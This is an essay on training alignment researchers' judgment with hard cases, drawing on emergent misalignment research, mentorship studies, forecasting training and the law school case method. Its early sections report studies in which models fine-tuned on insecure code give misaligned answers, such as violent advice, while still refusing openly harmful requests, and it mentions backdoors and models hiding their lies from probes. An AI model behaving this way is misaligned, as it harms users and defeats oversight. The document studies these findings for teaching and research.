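# Teaching alignment research judgment with hard cases

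## What are research judgment and a hard case?

Research judgment is the ability to choose well what to study and which experiment to run, and to interpret results well, before anyone knows how the work will turn out. Researchers often call it research taste. People who work on AI alignment need a good deal of it but get few chances to practise it because their results come slowly. One proposal is to give them a curated set of hard cases. A hard case is a written problem from real or realistic research on which informed people could make different choices, and it comes with material for judging the answer.

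Alignment is the work of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that backs such research, similarly describes it as developing systems that operate according to our goals "without unintended or harmful behaviours". The word can also mean a property of the finished system. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and whose intentions those are depends on the context. An alignment researcher might write tests of honesty, look for signs of deception inside a network, or deliberately give a model a fault to see how the fault spreads. Every project involves choosing which problem to work on, which experiment to run, and how to interpret unexpected results.

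### Three choices in one project

By the autumn of 2024, Jan Betley and several colleagues had submitted a paper on whether language models can describe behaviour they have picked up in training. It was good enough to publish, but they chose to strengthen it first, mainly by asking whether a model's awareness of its own behaviour could expose a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model acts. Betley's account, *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, describes going back to an experiment that had already failed, which involved training a model to write insecure code and then testing whether it is aware of doing so.

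This was a low priority at the time. While trying out the trained model, Betley asked it how aligned it was with human values, a question unrelated to the purpose of the experiment. The model rated itself much lower than the original model did. A colleague, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested checking whether the model was really misaligned by asking it for a napalm recipe, but it refused. They kept trying other questions, and eventually the model gave a clearly misaligned answer when asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs.

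A sensible researcher could have stopped at the refusal and dismissed the low self-rating as noise. But the napalm request was the wrong test, because Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks...*, found that models trained on insecure code typically still refuse openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to harmless ones. Betley attributes the discovery largely to luck. The team's final wording of the "three thoughts" question produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it once or twice would usually not have seen one.

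Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, against 0% for the original. To work out what they had found, the team trained three kinds of comparison model: one on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code but with a user who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. None behaved similarly. So the team hypothesized that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples, and not just their content, produces the effect, which they named emergent misalignment.

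*On Emergent Misalignment* reproduces an exchange in which Owain Evans, one of the team, told sceptics that researchers the team had surveyed before publication did not expect the result. Its meaning is still in dispute. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the popular reading that the model takes on an evil persona. They measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation, and found that questions nearer the training data drew worse answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That is good evidence about where the misbehaviour will show up, but weaker evidence that anyone should have foreseen it, so it doesn't overturn the survey finding.

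In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a model with risky financial advice and found that as few as 40 examples of safe advice realigned it. The fix seemed permanent, because more risky advice no longer misaligned the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice misaligned the model again.

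### Two definitions of research taste

Researchers agree that taste matters but disagree about how much of the above it covers. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defines it narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems to work on. This includes both choosing a project and deciding to leave it for a better one, since Olah counts attachment to a single direction as a failure of taste.

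Neel Nanda, who works in the same field, offered a much broader definition in 2025. He defines taste as "the set of intuitions and good judgment" that guides a researcher through every open-ended decision in a project, wherever there is no obvious way to find the right answer. These decisions include which problem to choose, which anomaly to pursue, which experiment would cleanly separate two explanations, and which claim from many messy findings is worth reporting. Nanda counts both gut feeling and explicit reasoning from knowledge of the field as part of taste. *Research Taste*, an entry by Arnold and patrickdward on the discussion site Alignment Forum, mentions only intuition.

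The emergent misalignment story shows rather little taste by Olah's definition, because the team had chosen a different problem. By Nanda's definition, nearly every step that mattered took taste: going back to a failed experiment, asking a stray question, carrying on after the refusal, and picking the comparison models. A teacher could exercise taste in Olah's sense by having learners rank a list of project ideas, but only Nanda's sense gives a reason to hand them an odd result and ask what to do next.

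People also use the term "research taste" loosely. *TastyBench*, a project for measuring taste in language models, repeats Nanda's wording almost exactly but then focuses on choosing experiments. A score for "research taste" may therefore measure any of several abilities, and it helps to check which. Research judgment, as defined at the start, is close to Nanda's sense of taste, but it leaves out writing up the work and covers all three choices.

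Research judgment also concerns the decision, not the luck that follows. A well-chosen experiment can produce nothing useful, and Betley's stray question led to a paper in *Nature* even though Betley could not later explain asking it. Someone who judged researchers by their results alone would wrongly see bad judgment in the first case and good judgment in the second.

### What makes a case hard

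A lot of research work takes skill without being a hard case. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum. For tasks at the "crisp" end, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree. For tasks at the "fuzzy" end, such as saying what a paper's findings imply, a good output is harder to specify and reasonable experts may disagree.

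Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has unusually many tasks where human judgment goes systematically wrong. A team that wants a more capable model can train one, score it on a benchmark, adjust and repeat, but a team can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by deploying it and watching. It has to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberate faults, and then judge how far the findings apply to the powerful model. Bowkis and colleagues also count deciding which research directions deserve people and money among these tasks.

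A hard case comes from the fuzzy end, but fuzziness is not enough. Bowkis and colleagues point out that recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy too, in that nobody can say exactly what makes the answer right, and yet everyone gets it right. A hard case needs a choice on which informed people could part ways. It also needs something to check the choice against. One drawn from the work on emergent misalignment might read:

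> A team has trained a model on insecure code, and the model now gives violent advice to people who ask it about their marriages. The team can do only one more training run this month: on secure code, on compliance with harmful requests, or on the same insecure code requested by a user who wants it for a class. Which run would you choose, and what would you conclude from each possible result?

Someone who suspects the training procedure would want the run on secure code. Someone who trusts the procedure might learn more from the classroom version, which keeps the code and changes only the apparent reason for writing it. The run on harmful requests would show whether the model has simply stopped refusing harmful requests. Betley and colleagues made all three comparisons, so a teacher can supply the outcomes and the later arguments about what they mean. This material is the answer key against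 which the teacher scores a response. It doesn't single out one correct run, because every comparison came back negative and ruled something out. But a learner who had confidently predicted violent advice from the classroom model would learn that the prediction was wrong and could ask why.

Researchers do disagree on choices like these. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, and estimated how often two researchers would prefer the same one of two proposals. Before any discussion, the estimate was 53%, where chance would give about 50%. It rose to 68% after the researchers had talked in pairs, counting only the preferences they felt strongly confident about. Transcripts of those discussions show real disagreements about whether a technique would work, but also cases where someone had misread the proposal. Only the disagreements about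 the technique can make a hard case, and a low agreement rate doesn't distinguish them from misreadings.

### Three ways of teaching from a problem

A hard case is material that a teacher can use in more than one way. The three methods with the longest record differ in what the learner sees first and who supplies the solution.

| Method | What the learner sees first | Who supplies the solution |
|---|---|---|
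| Case method | A documented decision, read before class | The people in the record made a decision; students defend or attack it while the teacher questions them |
| Problem-based learning | A problem, before the knowledge needed to deal with it | The students, working in a small group and learning what they need on the way |
| Worked example | A problem together with its full solution | The author, step by step |

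A teacher using the case method would have students read what Betley's team did in the emergent misalignment work, then press them on why the team trained those comparison models and not others. In problem-based learning, students would start from the violent answers, perhaps knowing little about how training changes a model, and would have to find that out for themselves. In a worked example, learners would study a written account of the result, the rival explanations and the comparison that tests each, with the reasons included.

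People often confuse the case method with problem-based learning, which shares some of its history. In *The Harvard Connection*, Servant-Miklos (2019) traces problem-based learning from Harvard's medical school in 1900 and its business school in 1920 to McMaster University in Canada, where it took shape in 1969, and concludes that it had changed enough to count as a separate method. Medical schools have added to the confusion with the term "case-based learning". *Comparing problem-based learning with case-based learning* (2007) describes this as small-group work with guided inquiry and more structure than problem-based learning. Evidence about case-based learning therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the case method used in law schools.

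### Effect size and transfer

Studies of teaching use all sorts of tests, and a gain of six points on one may be worth more than a gain of ten on another. To compare them, researchers convert the gain to an effect size: the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of the scores. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. Suppose researchers who have worked through a set of cases average 66 on a test of judgment, a similar group without the cases averages 60, and the standard deviation is 12. Then

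d = (66 − 60) / 12 = 0.5

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained researcher scores higher than about 69% of the untrained ones. With a standard deviation of 24, the same six-point difference would give d = 0.25, and the average trained researcher would outscore only about 60%. Some studies report g, which is d with a slight correction for small groups.

An effect size can mislead in at least two ways. First, it may be due to chance. With ten people in each group, a d of 0.5 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.4. Second, the test may have measured something other than judgment. Learners who had memorised the story of emergent misalignment would do well on questions about it, so d could be large even if their judgment had not improved.

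A teacher wants transfer, which means using something learned on one problem to solve a different one. For example, a learner who has studied the insecure-code case might then encounter a model trained on bad medical advice. If the learner asks which comparison model would rule out the most mundane explanation, something has transferred, though not very far. It would be farther transfer to notice, in a project on an unrelated subject, a mismatch in answer lengths like the one that tripped up Rao and colleagues. Choosing a better research problem a year later would be farther still, and is closer to what alignment needs.

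### The proposal as four claims

The idea of training alignment researchers on hard cases rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Teaching with cases and problems has improved judgment in professions that use it, such as law, medicine and engineering.
2. The improvement transfers, so that people decide better on problems they have not met before.
3. Alignment has usable cases: past or realistic decisions with enough documentation to put a learner in the researcher's position, and an answer key that can tell better responses from worse. The field has already tried a few exercises along these lines.
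4. Someone can measure the gain, with a test of research judgment good enough to show a difference between people who have had the training and people who have not.

The first two claims concern teaching in general, and most of the evidence on them comes from outside AI. The other two depend on alignment itself. If the third is false, even excellent results from law schools would not help, because there would be nothing trustworthy to teach from. If only the fourth is false, the training might work, but nobody could tell.

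## How do researchers learn judgment when results come slowly?

Scientists mostly learn research judgment by apprenticeship. A doctoral student works for years with someone more experienced, who suggests problems, criticizes plans and says when an idea isn't worth another month. New alignment researchers often learn this way too, and Nanda thinks a mentor may be the best way to learn research taste faster.

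### What apprentices pick up

The best-known evidence comes from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States for *Scientific Elite* (1977). Of 92 American laureates, 48 had worked under another laureate as students or junior colleagues. The laureates tended to say that they had learned how their teachers thought, how high to set their standards and which problems were worth working on, and that facts and techniques were the least of what they had gained.

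Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, had already offered an explanation in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Skilled people know things they cannot fully put into words, which Polanyi called tacit knowledge. An apprentice therefore has to absorb this knowledge by watching a master work, and may pick up rules that the master has never noticed following. One of Polanyi's examples is a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only ribs and a few blotches, and the radiologist seems to be making things up. After some weeks of looking at new X-rays while the radiologist talks, the student stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs.

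The student in Polanyi's example learns from a long series of pictures with an expert's commentary on each. A collection of written cases can at least try to imitate that, so Polanyi's argument doesn't necessarily rule out teaching judgment from them.

In a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that students learn a science mainly by working through its standard solved problems, or exemplars, and much less by learning its laws. Physics students often understand a chapter but can't do the exercises at the end. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, takes one form for a falling stone and another for a pendulum, and a student can't work out from the law alone which form a new problem needs. With practice, the student learns to see the new problem as similar to an old one. Kuhn thought scientists could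 make discoveries in the same way. Galileo saw a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum, and Huygens treated a solid pendulum as many small ones joined together. Daniel Bernoulli then worked out how water flows from a hole in a tank by seeing its resemblance to Huygens's pendulum.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for a set of alignment cases, though physicists, unlike alignment researchers, agree on the solutions to their exemplars. Nanda describes even the study of neural networks' inner workings, one of the more settled parts of alignment, as a field without a standard method that a newcomer could memorise and apply. A teacher of alignment would have to use some problems whose solutions are still in dispute.

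### Does the mentor cause the success?

Zuckerman's figures can't show that great teachers make great scientists, because great teachers can also choose the students they want, and future laureates may simply be good at finding each other. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis* notes that most of the laureates Zuckerman interviewed had been quite selective about their mentors, generally before either person had won the prize.

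In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to separate teaching from selection. They followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who never did but whose careers had looked the same until then on 11 attributes, including citations, number of students and university rank. If good students choose mentors by reputation, both groups of mentors should have attracted equally good students. The difference should be that the future prizewinners' students worked with someone who already had the skill to do prizewinning research, before the prize made that skill widely known.

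In the raw data, the future prizewinners' protégés were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves. After the researchers controlled for other characteristics of mentor and protégé, the figure fell to 2.1. The corresponding figure for election to the US National Academy of Sciences fell from 4.4 to 1.4.

Some details fit the idea that these mentors passed on judgment. The two groups of protégés found first jobs at similarly ranked universities. The future prizewinners' protégés had weaker early records, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, but overtook the others about ten years after graduating. Protégés also did better when they studied different topics from their mentors and wrote few papers with them, so they were not just inheriting a fashionable subject. Ma and colleagues suggest that the protégés had picked up tacit skills, such as how to select a problem, and applied them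 to other topics.

Selection could still account for part of the result. The study matches mentors on what a database records, but a student who visits two laboratories may notice that one professor asks much better questions, and the best students may be the most likely to notice. A mentor who wins a prize can also nominate former students for prizes later. The adjusted figure could instead be too low, because one of the controls is the protégé's own citation record, which a good mentor presumably improves. Only randomly assigning students to mentors would settle this, and Ma and colleagues rule that out because it could harm the students' careers.

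*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) found that among 18,856 biomedical researchers, postdoctoral mentors contributed more to success than graduate mentors did. This might mean judgment comes late in training, but postdoctoral mentors can choose among people who have already published, so selection is even harder to rule out as the explanation.

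Apprenticeship also doesn't scale easily. In Ma and colleagues' data, protégés did worse the more students their mentor had. So a field can't get many more people with good judgment just by giving each good mentor more students.

### Why experience alone teaches slowly

Researchers who get little time with a mentor can try to learn from their own results. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah points out that it often takes months to find out whether an idea was good, so a researcher gets feedback on their taste only a few times a year.

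Those few results are also noisy. Suppose one way of choosing projects succeeds 40% of the time and another only 20%. If a researcher tries each way five times, the worse one will do at least as well as the better one about 36% of the time. At three projects a year, collecting this weak evidence takes more than three years.

Nanda likens learning research judgment to training a neural network on very little data, but adds that some parts of research supply far more data than others. Researchers often learn within minutes or days whether they debugged code, interpreted a plot or designed an experiment well, but may wait months or years to learn whether they chose a good research problem. Nanda therefore expects judgment about experiments to improve much faster than judgment about projects, and advises beginners to rely on other people for decisions with slow feedback.

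Both researchers recommend substitutes for the missing feedback. Olah's first exercise is to list research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ratings that still seem wrong after some thought. A learner could get thirty ratings in an afternoon. Olah accepts that this feedback is worse than trying the idea, but there can be orders of magnitude more of it. Another of Olah's exercises is to compare what you expected from ideas you didn't pursue with what other people find when they try them. Researchers who brainstorm seriously have tens or hundreds of these ideas for every one they pursue, and other people will eventually try some of them.

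Nanda suggests that learners predict a mentor's answer before asking a question, such as whether to run experiment A or B. If the prediction is wrong, the learner should put the mentor's reasoning into their own words and ask what they have missed. Learners can also practice on published papers by stopping after the introduction and predicting the methods, results and limitations.

These exercises look like small hard cases, since the learner commits to an answer and then checks it. When learners check their answers against a mentor's ratings, which reflect the mentor's beliefs, a diligent learner may copy the mentor's errors. Checking against a paper's results shows what actually happened, but journals publish more successes than failures. Neither Olah nor Nanda has measured whether the exercises work. Olah says only that something like them seemed to help, both personally and with the occasional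 person Olah mentored or managed.

### When can anyone trust an intuition?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong. Gary Klein spent much of his studying fire commanders, who often made good decisions without comparing any options. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set two conditions for skilled intuition:

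1. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, signs that reliably go with what will happen.
2. The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Two researchers questioned them closely about particular infants and compiled a list of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. One of the researchers and another colleague confirmed the findings at a different hospital, then created a training programme for new nurses. So people can put at least some tacit knowledge into words when asked the right questions.

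Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the environment, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast, however much a person practises.

A baseless hunch can feel as compelling as a skilled one, so confidence doesn't help to tell them apart. People are also often expert in one part of their job and not in another. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will succeed and still have no idea whether its shares are cheap. Similarly, an alignment researcher who is excellent at finding flaws in experiments could be quite wrong about which research programme deserves the next two years, while feeling just as sure.

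Plentiful feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth gives the example of an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was known for spotting typhoid before the symptoms were clear. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues, one after another, and the diagnoses always proved right because the examinations spread the disease. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the setting where someone learns with the setting where they use what they learned. They call the environment kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically, in which case more experience may not help.

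### Three alignment tasks

A researcher might train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model is lying. The researcher has to design an experiment to test the probe, decide whether to spend the next year on probes, and judge whether probes would work on much more capable systems.

Experiment design meets both conditions fairly well. A missing control is a valid cue that something will go wrong, and the researcher can often run the missing comparison within days. The main danger is a flaw that nobody finds. If Rao and colleagues had not matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, they would have drawn a false conclusion from their apparent cure for emergent misalignment.

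Choosing the project is harder. Some cues are probably valid, such as whether a quick trial worked or whether any developer would use the result, but nobody has established how well they predict a project's success. Before they talked, the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed on which proposal was better barely more often than chance, which would be surprising if strong cues were plain to all of them. The opportunity to learn is definitely poor, because feedback is slow and is distorted in ways that Hogarth and colleagues describe in other settings. Failed projects tend to disappear from view. A laboratory that favours probes may assign its best people to them, so their success partly reflects that staffing. A researcher who drops a direction after one bad result never learns whether it would have worked.

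The researcher can't test the method on future systems because they don't exist yet. The researcher can learn how well probes work on present models, but a much more capable system might represent its lies differently or learn to hide them. Years of success on today's models would make the researcher more confident without testing that possibility. A teacher could give learners the evidence about a method from several years ago, ask whether it would work on the next generation of models, and then reveal what happened. This would be useful practice, but the lessons may not carry over if the next jump in capability differs from the last one.

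Hard cases can therefore help more with Kahneman and Klein's second condition than with the first. In an afternoon, someone can learn the outcomes of twenty projects that took other people years, including unpublished failures, but the cases can't make unpredictable outcomes predictable. They seem most promising for teaching project choice, provided that valid cues exist, because researchers already get fairly quick feedback on their experiments.

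### How much does practice explain?

Deliberate practice is, roughly, structured activity done specifically to get better at something. Macnamara et al. (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies that compared how much deliberate practice people had done with how well they performed. The amount of practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. It also explained more of the variation in predictable activities such as running (24%) than in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft (4%), which broadly fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition.

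The figure for professions is weak evidence against training researchers by practice. It comes from seven results covering 321 people, in computer programming, military flying, football refereeing and selling insurance. With so few people, the true figure could be as high as about 6%. Macnamara et al. also left out experiments comparing people who were trained with people who weren't, which are the studies that would show what a course of practice can do.

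K. Anders Ericsson, who introduced the idea of deliberate practice with two colleagues in 1993, objected to the definition. The original study concerned music students whose teachers diagnosed their individual weaknesses, set a goal and prescribed exercises they could repeat with immediate feedback. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, complain that the meta-analysis counted attending lectures and even watching one's own sport on television as deliberate practice. When they kept only the studies that met stricter criteria, practice explained 29% of the variation in performance, or 61% after they corrected for unreliable measurement. That correction depends on their own estimate of how well people remember years of past practice.

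Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, replied that Ericsson's definition had shifted over the years and that this made the theory hard to test. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, denied that the definition had shifted and quoted the 1993 paper in support of five criteria.

For alignment, the argument over percentages matters less than Ericsson's own requirement that deliberate practice, in the strict sense, take place in a field where teachers already know which exercises work, as music teachers do after centuries of trying. Alignment researchers don't have that knowledge. Ericsson and Harwell call individual, goal-directed work without such a teacher "purposeful practice", which is about the most that a first set of hard cases could offer. They expect little from simply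 doing one's job, which they call "naïve practice".

### A short course in forecasting

Experiments on forecasting give more direct evidence that brief training can improve judgment. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which five university groups tried to give the most accurate probabilities for political events. The researchers, who ran one of the groups, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training warned people about common biases and taught them to start from a reference class by asking how often similar events had happened before, and to average several estimates when they had them. The trained forecasters were more accurate.

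The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 75% on one of two outcomes, which then occurs:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) followed the training through four years of tournaments. The training took less than an hour and improved scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training. That is a good result for so little time, but it changes any one forecast only slightly. For the forecaster in the example, a 10% better score would mean saying about 76% instead of 75%.

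The tournament also offered unusually good conditions for learning. Its questions had definite answers, most of which arrived within months, and forecasters answered many of them. A similar course might well help alignment researchers predict how next week's experiment will turn out. It is much less clear that it would help them choose which experiment to run, because forecasters are given their questions, while researchers have to decide what to ask.

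### Learning from a panel's reasons

Klein's ShadowBox method, which grew out of work by the firefighter Neil Hintze, deals with choices more directly. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few actions to take or pieces of information to seek, and write down their reasons. They then see how a small panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. The experts give their rankings and reasons in advance, so one panel can serve any number of trainees.

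In an alignment version, the trainee might read that the probe has caught 95% of the lies in a test set, then rank four next steps: try lies on new subjects, examine how the team produced the lies, move to a larger model, or write up the result. Suppose the trainee puts the larger model first, because larger models matter more for safety. The panel puts it third, explaining that every lie in the test set came from a prompt that told the model to lie, so the probe may be detecting the instruction. With this explanation, the trainee learns what to look for next time, not just that they disagree with the experts.

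Klein and Joseph Borders tested ShadowBox with American soldiers and marines, and reported in 2016 that about half a day of training brought people's rankings closer to the experts'. This is encouraging for hard cases, because the method takes little time and is meant to teach judgment on problems without a single correct answer. But the trainees had studied experts' rankings during the training and were then tested on how well they matched them, so the result doesn't show whether they learned to make better decisions or only to predict the experts' answers.

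## What has the case method taught law students?

Law schools have the longest record of teaching judgment from written cases. Before law schools adopted the case method, most American lawyers learned as apprentices, as Ogloff, Lyon and colleagues (1999) recount in *More Than Learning to Think Like a Lawyer*. Some went to law school, where teachers lectured, assigned textbooks and often had students recite the rules from memory.

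Christopher Columbus Langdell, who became dean of Harvard Law School in 1870, replaced textbooks with judicial opinions, in which judges explain their decisions. Students read a few appeal court opinions before class, and Langdell then questioned them until they had worked out the legal principle themselves. According to Pettys in *The Analytic Classroom* (2012), Langdell thought law was a science with far fewer basic principles than people supposed, so a moderate number of cases would be enough to find them. The historian Bruce Kimball adds that Langdell, who had practised on Wall Street for fifteen years, apparently wanted to prepare students for a new kind of legal work that demanded a better command of past decisions. Many students, colleagues and practising lawyers opposed the change.

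Langdell's main aim was to teach the content of the law. By about 1900 his followers were backing away from the idea that law is a science with fixed principles, but they kept the method and now justified it as a way to train students to think like lawyers. This later justification is the one that matters for alignment. Business schools then adapted the method by replacing the court's opinion with an account of a company's problem. The account often stops before the manager decides, so students have to say what they would do.

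### One exchange in class

First-year students learn about personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant. They might read *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine*, a 1984 US Supreme Court case. The teacher calls on a student, often without warning, and asks for the facts. Kathy Keeton, who lived in New York, sued Hustler for libel in New Hampshire. Hustler wasn't based there either, but it sold thousands of copies in the state every month. The teacher then asks for the holding, the point of law the court decided. The student answers that New Hampshire's courts could hear the case, because Hustler regularly and deliberately sold its magazine there and Keeton's claim arose from those sales.

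The teacher then changes a fact and supposes that nobody in New Hampshire had heard of Keeton before the magazine arrived. The rule still seems to apply, because Hustler's sales are the same. But Keeton would have had no reputation in the state to lose, so the student must either defend an odd-looking result or add a condition to the rule. If the student says that the plaintiff must already be known in the state, the teacher might ask about someone who moves there a month later and finds that the neighbours know them only from the libel. The teacher might then suppose that Hustler sold nothing in New Hampshire and a traveller left one copy on a train there. The student should now say that the rule doesn't apply, because the court's power over Hustler came from the magazine's deliberate sales in the state.

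At oral argument in the real case, a justice raised the unknown-plaintiff question. The Court answered that a libel can harm a person's reputation even in a state where nobody knew of them before.

Teachers hope that such exchanges will build skill in reasoning by analogy. As *Exam Writing Instruction in a Classroom Near You* explains, a lawyer compares a new set of facts with those of a decided case and, if they are similar enough, predicts the same result. It is hard to know which similarities count. Experimenters do something related when they change one thing at a time, as Betley's team did with its comparison models. Unlike a law student, who can only argue about which similarities count, the team could train a model and see what happened.

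### Six weeks of case dialogue

Herring and Lynch (2012), in *Teaching Skills of Legal Analysis*, tested whether this kind of teaching improves reasoning across cases. They gave 71 first-year students a test, six weeks of classes on personal jurisdiction, and then a second test of comparable difficulty. The instructor taught only by case dialogue and explicitly aimed to improve the skill that the tests measured.

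One test used *Keeton* and the other used *Calder v. Jones*, another libel case. Students answered multiple-choice questions, some with several correct answers. For one question, they read the hypothetical about the unknown plaintiff and had to tick every plausible explanation of why it was or wasn't a problem for the rule Keeton's lawyer had proposed.

A student who starts with a high score has less room to improve, so the researchers looked at how much of the available improvement each student achieved:

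normalized gain = (second score − first score) / (maximum score − first score)

Herring and Lynch measured each student's gain as a fraction of the points the student could still gain. On a ten-point test, a student who goes from 4 to 6 has gained two of six available points, or 0.33, and a student who goes from 8 to 9 has gained one of two, or 0.5. They found no significant gain for the class as a whole, because some students improved but most did not.

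The study covered only one unit of one course, and it could have missed a small effect. With 71 students, a comparison like this has about an 80% chance of detecting an average gain one-third as large as the standard deviation of the gains. The result is still disappointing, because the six weeks of teaching were aimed at the skill being tested.

Evensen (2009), in *Developing an assessment of first-year law students' critical case reading and reasoning*, tested first-year and third-year students on a similar skill and found no significant gain over the first year or over all three years of law school. This makes it harder to blame the earlier result on the course lasting only six weeks. However, law students take many kinds of class in three years, so Evensen's result concerns legal education in general more than the case method.

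Pettys describes an experiment that Edward Kimball and Larry Farmer reported in 1979. Brigham Young University randomly assigned second-year students to one of three versions of a course on the law of evidence. The first group used a conventional casebook. The second read a treatise and discussed problems in class. The third read the treatise and worked through problems on a computer, which then showed them the teacher's answers and explanations. All three groups did about equally well on the same final exam. This is evidence against any large advantage for cases, at least in learning what the exam tested, but the exam may have rewarded knowledge of the rules more than skill in using them.

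### How stronger students read a case

Evensen had also studied how students read opinions. According to ABA Journal's *Researcher Says Law Students Need to Learn to Read Like Lawyers*, the better students spent more of their time forming expectations, asking themselves questions and relating the text to their purpose in reading it. In a 1995 study cited in slides from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2018), questioning strategies made up about 59% of the reading strategies of students in the top quarter and 40% for those in the bottom quarter. Students in the bottom quarter paraphrased and underlined more.

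*Legal Reading and Success in Law School* (Christensen, 2007) found a similar pattern among first-year students who had taken the same first-semester classes, and linked their reading strategies to their grades. These findings don't show that the strategies caused the grades, because a student who already understands the law can ask better questions about an opinion, while one who doesn't may have to paraphrase just to follow it. Still, they suggest that two students in the same class can read a case quite differently, and that a teacher who hears only one of them speak may not notice.

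### What happened when students wrote and got comments

Herring taught the class in a follow-up study at the University of Pittsburgh, and 82 first-year students completed the study. Everyone attended the same case discussions, but a randomly chosen group also did a short writing assignment during the unit on personal jurisdiction. Working mostly in pairs, these students explained why each possible answer to three questions from the first test was right or wrong. Herring then gave them a sample answer, a kind of worked example, and individual comments on their reasoning. The other students spent a similar amount of time solving a problem in small groups, and did the writing assignment only after the unit and the second test.

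| Group | Average on first test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing during the unit (40 students) | 3.36 | 4.75 | 5.12 |
| Writing after the unit (42 students) | 3.64 | 4.03 | 4.63 |

By the second test, the students who had done the writing had an average normalized gain of 0.15. The others, who had so far done only case dialogue and the group exercise, averaged −0.01, much like the class in the original study.

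This evidence is promising but weaker than it looks. The difference in gains between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. The writing assignment also used the test's questions, so students may have partly learned how to handle that sort of question. On the final exam, the early writers averaged 67.8 and the others 69.3, not a significant difference. But both groups had done the writing by then, so the exam is not a clean comparison. It may also have tested a different skill, since according to *Exam Writing Instruction in a Classroom Near You*, traditional law exams mostly call for applying rules and much less for comparing cases.

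There is better evidence that feedback in one course helps students in others. In *The impact of individualized feedback on law student performance*, Schwarcz and Farganis (2017) studied first-year law students at the University of Minnesota, who are divided into sections, each with its own set of professors. Some professors give individual feedback during the course, and others give only the final grade, as most teachers of core first-year courses have done for over a century. Two sections sometimes happen to take a class together, so the researchers could compare students in the same class who had received different amounts of feedback elsewhere.

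Students whose section had a professor who gave individual feedback did consistently better in the shared classes. After the researchers controlled for admission test scores, college grades and background, the advantage was close to a third of a grade increment. They estimate that this is equivalent to the effect of scoring 3.7 points higher on the Law School Admission Test. The effect was stronger among students whose test scores and college grades were below the school's median. Students evidently applied something they had learned in one subject to others, though it may have been skill in writing law exams as much as legal judgment.

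Practice on complex cases also seems to help. Glöckner, Towfigh and Traxler (2013), in *Development of Legal Expertise*, analysed 71,405 observations from a year in which advanced law students began to practise such cases. Performance rose with the number of practice exams students took. Practice in other areas of law helped about as much as practice in the area of the exam, which suggests that students were learning something general. But this was not an experiment, and the more determined students may have taken more practice exams.

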